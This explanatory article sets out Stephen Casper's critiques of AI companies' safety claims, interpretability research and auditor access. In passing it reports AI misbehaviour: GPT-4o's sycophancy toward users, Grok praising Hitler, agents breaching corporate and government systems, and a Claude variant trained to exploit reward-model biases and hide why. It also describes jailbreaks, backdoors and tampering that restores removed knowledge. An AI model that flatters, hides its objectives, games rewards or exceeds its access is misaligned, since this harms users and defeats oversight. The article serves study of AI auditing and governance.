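# Stephen Casper's criticisms of frontier AI developers' safety claims and transparency

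## Who is Stephen Casper, and why does he distrust AI companies' account of safety?

Stephen Casper, known as Cas, is a computer scientist and assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He works on safeguards for AI models and on AI governance, and he often criticises what the leading AI companies say about the safety of their products. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in June 2026 that he entered the field in 2018 after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. At first he worked on alignment and on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In 2022 and 2023 he came to think that society lacked the ability to govern AI more than it lacked technical tools, and he now splits his time about evenly between governance and technical work. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference,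 lists him in April 2025 as a doctoral student of Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a research resident at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. According to his Harvard Kennedy School biography, he writes for the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, and "never has and never will work for big tech". With Anka Reuel he runs a Harvard lab that, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*, evaluates AI systems and examines which governance measures work.

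A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It makes a safety claim when it states publicly that a model, method or policy keeps risk acceptably low. It usually supports the claim with an evaluation report, which describes the tests it ran on the model and is often part of a longer document called a system card. Casper uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what its creators or operators intend, whether or not their intentions are good. Safety washing means presenting work that does little to reduce risk as safety work, in order to gain trust or avoid rules.

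Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. White-box access allows a person to inspect and modify the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal computations. Casper needed white-box access for his doctoral work, in which he tampered with models' weights and internal states to find out what harmful behaviour he could still bring out. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model remotely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts meant to be understandable to people.

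### The argument of the 2025 essay

AI safety research grew largely out of a worry about optimisers, systems that pursue a goal so effectively that they damage whatever the goal leaves out. Casper shares this worry, but he told Shapira that the optimisers he fears most are the companies and countries in charge of powerful AI, ahead of any AI system that goes rogue. He is baffled by people who join AI companies to solve alignment, because they understand why a powerful optimiser is dangerous but fail to apply that reasoning to their employer. If he is right, a developer's account of safety is incomplete even when all its claims about the model are true, because the developer is part of the hazard.

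Casper had set out the reasoning in March 2025 in the essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He opens with a question that people in AI safety constantly ask each other, "What are your timelines?", meaning how soon they expect transformative AI. He objects to the underlying assumption that humanity will either secure or lose its future at one critical moment. He expects a long series of developments with no end point.

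He argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely because global power structures resist overthrow, and because a coalition that could dominate the world might not do so. Nuclear weapons might have let one country control the world in the 1940s, but none did. So he plans for a world in which the technology spreads, where some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

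The next step sorts the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Some catastrophes would come from systemic effects, with no particular culprit. Others would come from the choices of identifiable people, and Casper places these on a range from pure accident to clear intent. A careful laboratory whose well-tested model does something nobody wanted would sit at one end and a terrorist at the other, with a firm that knowingly skips a test somewhere between them. Alignment helps mostly near the accidental end. It would suffice for safety, he argues, only under two conditions:

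1. no catastrophe results from systemic effects;
2. the people in control of the AI are reliably benevolent and responsible.

He calls both highly uncertain. The second looks close to hopeless once one accepts his premise that the technology will spread.

Casper's main analogy is to nuclear technology. He writes that the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved, since the technology reliably produces energy or destroys cities, whichever its users want. He is glad that reactors seldom fail catastrophically, but the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. Based on the history of war and engineering disasters, he concludes that the people who trigger an AI catastrophe are very unlikely to have been following the best safety practices of their day.

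The analogy supports the point about sufficiency well, because a tool that does exactly what its owner wants can still kill millions. It gives much less support to the claim that rogue AI is a minor part of the risk, because a warhead has no goals. One commenter on the essay accused Casper of leaving out the danger that alignment research began with, an AI with its own aims. That is a little unfair, because Casper does mention rogue systems, though mainly to say that the predominance of that concern is puzzling.

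Casper ends the essay with three priorities: more capacity in government, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters. He also observes that describing catastrophic risk as an alignment problem is convenient for the leading companies, because solving it on their terms could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. He later developed this suspicion into the charge that alignment research serves as safety washing.

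### Preventable incidents and an image generator

By the time of the 2026 interview, three incidents had given Casper better evidence than an analogy. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became so eager to agree with and flatter its users that, by his account, it sometimes coached them towards suicide. Later that year Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Around the turn of 2026, Grok let users of Musk's social network produce undressed images of other people.

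Casper told Shapira that researchers understood all the relevant causes by the end of 2023. They knew that models tend towards sycophancy, are sensitive to fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), and overgeneralise in silly ways unless someone tests them hard for it. Other companies, he said, did a reasonably good job of avoiding what happened to GPT-4o. He does not count the undressing incident as a machine learning problem, because the company could have withheld the permission. None of the three incidents involved the exotic failures that researchers like to discuss, such as a model that feigns good behaviour. He therefore expects that for each AI catastrophe that strikes a benevolent developer following best practice, roughly 10 or 100 will come from people who ignored best practice or meant harm.

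Three incidents at two companies are too few to support a ratio like that, and Casper picked them because they fit. They do support the narrower claim that a developer can know how to prevent a failure and release the product anyway. A company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously therefore gives outsiders little evidence that it ran the obvious checks.

Events later in 2026 fit his pattern less well. In June he had said that if a rogue AI took over the world, it would come from a reckless actor with an open-weight model, or from Musk, and not from the most responsible company using its best safeguards. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reported that by October, rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. These breaches fell far short of a takeover, and Casper could reply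 that these companies had not followed best practice either. Still, agents that break into systems without anyone intending it are much closer to the classic alignment worry than a chatbot that flatters its users.

His other piece of evidence is OpenAI's handling of DALL-E 2, an image generator far better than its predecessors, which the company released in April 2022. OpenAI "absolutely nailed it", in his words. The company filtered the training data, screened prompts, had testers attack the system before release, offered it only through a closed interface and banned accounts that broke the rules. Casper, who has studied non-consensual deepfakes since 2022, told Shapira that he has never found any evidence that an online community consistently used DALL-E 2 to make such deepfakes.

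Stable Diffusion, a model of similar ability, came out four months later. Anyone could download it, and its developers had trained it on internet data with little filtering, including a lot of pornography. Better models, datasets, guides and communities followed. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, for a 26,000% rise in deepfake video between 2024 and 2025. A rise that large must have started from a small base, but the direction is hard to dispute. DALL-E 2 remained safe throughout, but this did very little to protect people from others who wanted to make fake nude images of them.

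This argument is behind his slogan that nobody can "make AI safe by making safe AI". He therefore advises assuming that any harmful capability an AI system could have will some day exist in a system without safeguards, and working to make incidents rarer and easier to endure. He compares this to how societies handle crime, which they don't expect to abolish.

How far the DALL-E 2 case applies to frontier models depends on how long open imitators take to follow closed models. In 2022, it took four months. A longer gap gives governments and possible victims more time to prepare, so caution by the first developer would be more useful than it was with DALL-E 2. The case could also support controls on open releases, which is a different conclusion from placing less value on alignment.

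### Replies to the essay

The sharpest reply came from Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment and asked whom Casper thought he was arguing against. Byrnes said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance and competitive races, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had left technical alignment entirely to work on governance. Casper answered that he cared more about what people do than what they say, and that large parts of the community act as though alignment were enough, including most people who work on interpretability and on deception by models. Byrnes thought this was circular, because Casper was defining the community as the people who do technical work and then criticizing them for doing it. Another commenter said that he does technical research because he is best at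 it and gives almost all his donations to governance. The critics have the stronger argument here, at least about individuals. Casper's complaint is stronger against the companies, and he said later in the thread that they and their allies were his intended audience.

Byrnes also held that alignment is necessary even if insufficient. Without it, he argued, more and more people will get hold of a profitable recipe for building powerful systems that do not care whether humans live. Casper disagreed, because he thought it more likely than not that "we're already sufficiently good at it". Byrnes called that a coherent position and told him to write it up separately, since readers could agree that governance is in poor shape without accepting that alignment is easy.

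Casper and Byrnes agreed that a catastrophe would probably not come from people following best practice, but they drew opposite lessons from this. Byrnes said that virologists in Wuhan study dangerous viruses under weak precautions, yet the strictest class of laboratory was still worth inventing. Casper replied that he was glad such laboratories exist and did not want alignment solutions to go away. He objected that frontier companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness deserves, and that progress on it also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous.

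Casper never gave a reason in the thread to think that present methods will work for much more capable systems. He referred Byrnes to his paragraph about best practices, but that paragraph is about who causes disasters, and it could be entirely right even if the best practices of 2030 fail. By June 2026 his view had hardened. He told Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, though not work like his own on removing dangerous capabilities from models.

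A different commenter objected to the word "neverending". The commenter argued that if people manage to control or align AI far more competent than themselves, they will no longer face today's institutional problems, because being smarter solves most coordination failures. The struggle would then last a few decades at most, and its outcome would depend largely on technical factors. Casper took this to assume that ordinary institutions will, or should, lose control to some small regime. He thought that unlikely and warned that people can easily use such a view to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied assuming this and said that institutions would change, as they did with the internet and the spread of democracy, and that their successors would govern better. Casper apologised for implying that the commenter wanted humans to lose control, but he did not answer the revised argument.

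### How likely he thinks catastrophe is

Casper puts the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)", at 5 to 10%. He told Shapira, whose own figure is around 50%, that this makes him a doomer in some groups and one of the least worried people in others. He considers the risk high enough to make preventing a catastrophe the top priority. Much of his concern is about a gradual process in which people hand over more and more to AI systems and end up idle, without economic or political leverage over the systems' owners.

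Casper imagines the yearly chance of extinction reaching a lower peak and declining slowly, whereas people who talk about timelines tend to imagine a tall spike around the arrival of superintelligence. The 1960s were a bad decade for nuclear risk, he said, but surviving them did not make the world safe from nuclear war.

Shapira thought their real disagreement was about whether people could recover from mistakes with AI. Casper expects people to make mistakes, suffer for them and fix the problem, as OpenAI and xAI did, whereas Shapira thinks a mistake with superintelligence would be the last one. Casper agreed that he sees more room for recovery, but insisted that his point about blame doesn't depend on it. He thinks even a sudden and final disaster would have a foreseeable cause that somebody neglected.

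Shapira also objected that at odds as low as 5 to 10%, he would start to favour speeding AI up, since good AI might reduce other dangers such as nuclear war. Casper does not trust the benefits to arrive by default. He cited an estimate that 16% of the world's people use generative AI, and noted that 26% do not use the internet. He therefore regards promises of cures and abundance as unserious unless they come with a plan for reaching everyone else.

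He therefore supports slowing AI development and would welcome a treaty to pause the development of superintelligence. If he were dictator, he would slow AI progress tenfold, mostly by burdening the companies with taxes, liability and other constraints. He concedes some force to the argument that delay could make a later failure worse, just as a climber is better off slipping near the ground than high up. In June 2026 he doubted that a treaty was politically possible, and said that advocates should prepare for a large incident that could make one possible.

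Four months later he published a study of a hypothetical incident of this kind. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack. Casper told Pazzanese that he and his coauthors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He predicts that the model used will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed-weight frontier model with poor safeguards. This leaves out only closed models with good safeguards. Since almost any safeguards will look poor after an attack, the prediction needs a standard for "poorly safeguarded" set in advance.

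## What does he mean when he accuses companies of safety washing?

Casper has used the term "safety washing" in two ways that call for different evidence. In May 2024, he suspected Anthropic of promoting its interpretability research as safety work before anyone had shown it was useful. By June 2026, he was saying that alignment research serves as safety washing even when the research succeeds. The 2024 suspicion is easier to check because he had written down in advance what would impress him.

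### Ten predictions about one paper

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. Anthropic had earlier made the method work on a tiny one-layer network, but nobody knew whether it would work on a model that people used.

As a language model processes a piece of text, its middle layer produces a long list of numbers. An SAE learns to rebuild that list as a weighted sum of patterns, called features, drawn from a stock of millions. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and heavy use of features, so the SAE describes each piece of text with only a few of them. The largest SAE in the paper had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active at a time on average, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity.

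Many features matched a recognisable concept. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to say it was the bridge. Other features responded to insecure code, scam emails, flattery and secrecy. In one experiment, a user told Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely claimed to have done so. When the researchers amplified a feature for inner conflict, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. Templeton and colleagues called the work very preliminary and warned that a model can contain a feature for lying without being deceptive.

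Casper, who posts on LessWrong as scasper, published ten predictions about the paper on 5 May, sixteen days before it came out. A forecaster later reprinted them in a Manifold betting question about the following year, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

| | Predicted result | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People inspect what activates a feature and judge whether it looks coherent | 99% | Yes |
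| 2 | Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down and watch the behaviour change | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through SAE features beats other cheap fine-tuning methods | 20% | No |
| 5 | The model loses unforeseen harmful abilities while the SAE is running | 20% | No |
| 6 | Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
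| 7 | They find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| 8 | The SAE flags abnormal inputs without having seen examples of them | 15% | No |
| 9 | Researchers toughen the model by training it against disturbances to SAE features | 10% | No |
| 10 | They make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the features they found | 5% | No |

Casper published his verdict on the day of the paper's release, as a late addition to *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series arguing that researchers should judge interpretability tools by how useful they are to engineers. Under his scoring rule, a paper gains 1 − p points for each result it achieves and loses p points for each it misses, where p is the probability he had assigned to that result. The probabilities added up to 3.74 and the paper achieved three results, so it scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded from this that it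 had underperformed his expectations.

The score is poor evidence of that. If the probabilities are right, the rule gives zero on average, but individual scores vary by luck. If the ten predictions are independent, Casper's numbers imply about a 43% chance of a score of −0.74 or worse. The pattern he saw, in which all the likely results happened and none of the unlikely ones did, was the most probable outcome, at about 25%. The last seven probabilities add up to one, so he expected one of those unlikely results to happen on average, and none did.

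Some of the seven were also odd things to expect from this paper. Templeton and colleagues had set out to learn whether SAEs would scale. Casper himself had written that the fourth and fifth items would not really be interpretability, and that he did not think Anthropic was working on the ninth. The list is more useful for separating two kinds of result. Researchers had already published results like the first three, but most of the others would have required SAEs to match existing tools at a practical task. The paper showed none of these, which supports his complaint better than the score does.

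### Whether Anthropic oversold the result

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but objected that the researchers had looked for results where they were easiest to find. They looked through the features, picked one that seemed interpretable and showed that it did something. He wanted them to start with a list of changes that someone else had chosen, try to make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of fine-tuning and other standard methods.

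He also found the claims too broad, citing the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". Readers could take it to mean that the models are now interpretable, while the authors could defend it as a claim about only some features. He faulted the paper for leaving out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a unit seems to represent one concept only because of the texts researchers happened to check. He wrote that peer review normally catches such problems, but that Anthropic does not take part in it. The company and its staff promoted each new result heavily, and the *New York Times* ran an article on the day of release.

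His charge that the examples were selected is partly unfair. Templeton and colleagues said they chose their four opening examples because these were easy to interpret. They also drew 100 features and 100 of the model's neurons at random and had another Claude model score how interpretable each one was. The features scored significantly higher on average.

They also compared SAE features with one rival method, linear probes, for a few concepts. These probes are directions in a model's internal activity, which they found by subtracting its activity on counterexamples from its activity on examples. They could not interpret any of the probes, and in most cases could not steer the model with them, even where steering with SAE features worked. But they had built the probes from very few examples, and they wrote that it "remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice". They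 did not include a comparison with fine-tuning, so Casper's main demand remained unmet.

One commenter asked why the steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that they had earned the paper its third result, but that nobody had compared them with other ways of editing a model. He accepted that a fair comparison would be hard, since training an SAE takes a lot of computing power before any edits can be made. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders could run many of the tests Casper wanted, but could not have run the scaling experiment.

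The argument was sharpest over policy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem in AI. Casper wrote that the way Anthropic presented its work seemed to have led to this claim. Commenters replied that Anthropic had never said anything like this. The paper had a section on its authors' inability to evaluate their method, and Chris Olah, one of those authors, had told the *New York Times* that many other challenges lay ahead. One commenter thought a16z was simply lying.

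Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair". He granted that Olah and his colleagues are good at saying how much remains to be done, but still thought sweeping headline claims feed the misconception. He had no evidence that a16z had relied on Anthropic's wording, and an investor that dislikes regulation could easily hold the misconception without being misled by a research paper.

Casper wrote only that he was "starting to wonder" whether safety washing explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did. He suspected a motive, but scientists who were merely excited by an early result would have written much the same paper. He still went on to co-write the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others, including Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who had both worked on the SAE paper.

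### Tests since 2024

By October 2024 Casper was more hopeful. In a new post he ranked interpretability research in five tiers, from lowest to highest: assertion, basic science, toy demonstrations, useful engineering, and a net benefit for safety. He placed Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model altered to keep bringing up the bridge, high among the toy demonstrations. He thought useful engineering had "barely" begun, with the work of Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

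He also made eight predictions about what the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would achieve, each requiring SAEs to be competitive with suitable alternatives. He gave a 60% chance that the paper would find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, and 20% or less to each of the other predictions. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the contents of the "next paper" depend on trivial publishing decisions, and advised him to predict what would be published by a given date instead. The critic also thought the probabilities were too high in total. Casper stood by them because they implied an average of only 1.65 successes, but conceded that the critic had a good point and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did one thing really well.

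Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published on 13 March 2025, describes a much better test, in which one team gave a version of Claude a secret flaw and other teams tried to find it. The first team trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One invented bias was giving higher scores to any recipe that contained chocolate. The team then trained Claude to exploit some of the biases and to hide why. Three of the four investigating teams found the cause. The fastest team used one researcher, who found it in 90 minutes by searching through SAE features.

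Anthropic then tried a simpler method for comparison, as Casper had been asking. Searching the training documents for text similar in meaning to the successful team's prompt found the incriminating material just as well. The SAE did better when the investigator knew only a symptom. When the starting point was an omelette recipe that included chocolate, text search found more recipes, whereas the SAE showed active features about reward-model biases. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the chocolate to appear. Even so, Anthropic concluded that its work "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice".

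Casper responded four days later with a post titled *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*, the latest in his series. The audit had found a problem but not fixed it. In the comments, Casper explained that he was assuming the same features could also be used to steer the model. He estimated that identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge. He added that in practice a developer would probably fix it with more adversarial fine-tuning, which would leave diagnosis as the role of interpretability.

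The Manifold betting question on SAEs resolved "no" in June 2025. A "yes" required researchers to achieve at least eight of his original ten results within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The question's creator presumed that they had not and allowed a short period for objections before settling it. Three of the ten had already happened, so a "yes" needed five of the seven hard ones, and the outcome is compatible with decent progress.

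Google DeepMind's researchers independently moved towards Casper's position. By July 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs the company's interpretability team, considered SAEs overrated and had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely. He later argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, which *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes as grounding the work in safety tasks with measurable results. The post contrasts this with "ambitious" interpretability, which tries to understand a network fully from the bottom up. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, likewise argue that the field lacks good criteria for judging its methods more than it lacks methods, and that findings should be judged by whether they help someone make a decision. Casper had been saying this since 2023, and he credited others with saying it for years before him.

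In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Its researchers gave them to AI agents investigating the same kind of deliberately flawed model as in the 2025 audit. These agents found the root cause of the flaw more effectively than those using the baseline methods. They had no access to the training data that had caused the flaw, so they could not have found the cause by searching the documents.

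This meets Casper's demand for a practical task on which interpretability outperforms a competing method, and the 2025 audit meets his demand for a test whose answer investigators don't know beforehand. Neither meets his harder requests, such as fixing a fault that nobody planted or making arbitrary edits better than fine-tuning does. In some other auditing tests, agents did best with black-box tools. Still, the claim that Anthropic avoids testing its interpretability work against alternatives, though reasonable in May 2024, is now out of date.

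### Alignment research that works

In the October 2024 post, Casper had already wondered whether he should have spent less time on the failures of interpretability and more on what would happen if it succeeded. He thought successful interpretability would probably favour defenders, because removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that companies would use it only for good, and he wrote that unless it reduced risk overall, the whole effort would have been a waste from a safety point of view.

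In 2026 he extended this accusation to alignment research as a whole, telling Shapira that it is a "perfect locus of safety washing". He argued that a company can build whatever it was going to build, point to the unintended consequences it has avoided, and never discuss what its products or business model do to the world. Companies then use the prospect of solving alignment to justify moving fast. This criticism follows from his view that the companies themselves are the main danger.

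Casper's accusation in 2024 depended on whether the research worked, so Anthropic could answer it by beating a baseline, and to some extent it has. The 2026 version is about how companies behave once they have the results, so no experiment on a model could answer it.

His main argument about that behaviour draws on the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Each engine needed less fuel for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, so people used far more of it. Casper thinks safety research has a similar effect on AI, and he called this the worst thing about alignment. If a company can build a very powerful system at less risk to itself or to humanity, it becomes more likely to build and deploy one, and the total risk may go up.

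Suppose total risk equals the number of deployments multiplied by the risk of each. If research halves the risk per deployment, total risk rises only if deployments more than double. After a 10% cut, deployments would have to grow by more than 11%. Economists call it a rebound when extra use cancels only part of a saving, and this is common. Casper's argument requires a stronger effect, in which extra use more than cancels the saving.

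He described a mechanism to Shapira but gave no data. He said that he struggles to see how AI could be outside such a regime, and that it seems "very completely plausible". An estimate would require knowing how many launches companies delay or drop for safety reasons, and how many of those go ahead once a fix arrives. His own favourite examples are evidence against a large effect. If OpenAI and xAI released products with faults they already knew how to prevent, then safety concerns were not holding them back much, and better safety techniques would not lead to many more launches.

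Two versions of the argument rest on weaker assumptions. Casper said that the reduction in risk may be real or merely perceived. If it is only perceived, any increase in deployment makes things worse because nothing offsets it, which is safety washing in the ordinary sense. Shapira gave the other version, remarking that the Jevons paradox might be unnecessary. He said companies keep making AI better at doing what people want, so naturally everyone speeds up. On that view, alignment is part of what makes the product worth buying.

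### What he would halt

Casper said that if he had a button that stopped research on automated alignment, scalable oversight and superalignment, he would think about it and was "pretty sure" he would press it. Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the work of aligning AI. Scalable oversight research looks for ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them, and superalignment research aims to make superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He said these are exactly what he would advertise to the public as benevolent research if he secretly wanted his company to deploy powerful systems more recklessly. But someone who sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster would fund the same projects, so they are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

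He exempts work that strictly reduces what a system can do, including his own research on suppressing capabilities. He described its aim as building "dumber systems that are safer because they're dumb in certain domains". This makes sense as a guard against misuse, because nobody, including the company that made the model, can abuse an ability it lacks.

The Jevons argument, however, applies to Casper's own work too. A developer that can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model has one less reason not to release it. The problem is most acute for open-weight models, which Casper focuses on. He hopes researchers can make these models' safeguards ten times harder to remove, but if they did, cautious companies would surely release more such models. He might reply that the gain in safety would outweigh the risk from extra releases, but alignment researchers can say the same about their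 work.

Shapira objected mainly on political grounds. He already has to persuade people that AI will be extremely powerful, that development should pause and that the alignment teams are not doing enough, and Casper wanted to add that those teams are doing harm. "No, please don't throw this into the mix," Shapira said. Casper answered that he stood by the claim and might soon be defending it whatever the consequences.

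Shapira and Casper are unimpressed by alignment research for opposite reasons. Shapira and those who share his view expect today's methods to become irrelevant once AI is much more capable, while Casper expects alignment to go well enough and fears what companies will do with it. Casper would also pause the development of superintelligence, which is consistent with halting alignment research, since there is little need to align a system that nobody is building. If governments refused the pause and researchers stopped working on alignment anyway, companies would build the same systems with less idea of how to control them. That would be tolerable only if Casper is right that existing methods are nearly good enough.

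## Why does he say outsiders need deeper access to AI models?

Outsiders can check whether a developer's safety methods are good enough only if the developer gives them access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that developers were giving them too little. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the most advanced closed models had mainly sent prompts and read the replies.

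The paper places grey-box access between this black-box access and full white-box access. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The paper also introduces "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on a model remotely but cannot copy its weights. An auditor can have outside-the-box access with or without any of these.

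### An auditor who finds nothing

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone make a virus more contagious. She sends 3,000 prompts and gets no useful help. If typical users write prompts like hers, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of their prompts would succeed. But an attacker will look for unusual prompts, which her figure does not cover.

Two different models could have produced the auditor's result. One never learned the virology, because its developer filtered it out of the training data. The other learned it and was then trained not to share it. Someone may still get the information out of the second model by finding a new trick, or by stealing the model and retraining it. The auditor cannot tell from the replies which model she has.

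If she could fine-tune the model, she could train it briefly on a few related examples. Knowledge that comes back after so little training was probably there all along. With training records, she could also see whether the developer had filtered the data. Neither check is conclusive, since she might fine-tune the model badly and the filter might have missed things, but both would help answer a question she can't settle with prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that people who can alter a model can usually bring back knowledge that others have tried to remove, so a clean result from prompts is weak evidence about the worst the model could do.

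Casper and colleagues gave other reasons why testing with prompts can mislead. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they have often missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). Prompts also test the whole product at once, so if a filter blocks a dangerous reply, the auditor learns nothing about the model behind it.

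Test results also depend on who writes the prompts, and a developer that knows the test can train a model to pass it without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers. When a prompt does expose a fault, it gives little idea of the cause, but this is a weaker argument for outside access because the developer already has white-box access and can diagnose a fault that an outsider reports.

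### What auditors could do with more

With white-box access, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to construct attacks instead of guessing at them. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. Auditors can also disturb a model's internal activity directly. Some failures are easier to trigger this way than with any prompt a person would think of, so if a model withstands it, that is stronger evidence that it is safe.

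To show how interpretability can help auditors, Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Prompts can only produce examples of the chatbot doing this or not. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple program to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't be pandering to them. The researchers admit that such methods are imperfect, and interpretability's mixed record as a safety tool supports this.

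Outside-the-box information helps auditors decide where to look. If they learn that a company hired its human raters from one narrow group, they know which biases to test for. Researchers who could examine widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results show what a company has already checked and how it responded to the problems it found. This matters a good deal if the company is part of the hazard, as Casper believes.

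The 2024 paper concludes that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025), which Casper co-wrote, builds on this conclusion with a template for auditors to report their level of access, computing power, time and funding. The 2024 paper also warns that a poor audit can do harm by winning trust it doesn't deserve, which makes it useful for safety washing.

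### What evaluators get, and what they could get

Two years later, Casper co-authored *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which found that outside evaluators still often had only black-box access, little information they could verify, and days instead of weeks to work. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Casper and his co-authors say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

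The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so the authors proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, safety measures, the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
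| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, word probabilities, responses of safety filters | Deployment settings, detailed methods of the company's tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All internal activity, custom forms of fine-tuning, the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

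Even AL1 would give evaluators about four times as long as the Claude evaluators had. The paper still calls AL2 "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today", arguing that it is unlikely to pose serious security risks and that existing safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Companies have also granted parts of it at different times. For instance, OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details of their safety filters. The authors knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

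Casper called for white-box access in 2024, but a 2026 paper he co-authored treats it as experimental. The change is smaller than it seems because the 2026 paper classes fine-tuning as grey-box access, while the 2024 paper counted it as white-box. AL2 would therefore still let the virus auditor fine-tune the model, which was the tool she most needed.

### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers' main objection is that auditors could leak model weights or trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues take this seriously, citing researchers who worked out details of a model's architecture just from the word probabilities it returned. Records of how an evaluator bypassed a model's safeguards would help attackers, and evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another.

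The technical safeguard is to let auditors work through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit those tests to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once, because some kinds of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

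One physical safeguard is to have auditors work on the developer's premises, which avoids much of this difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

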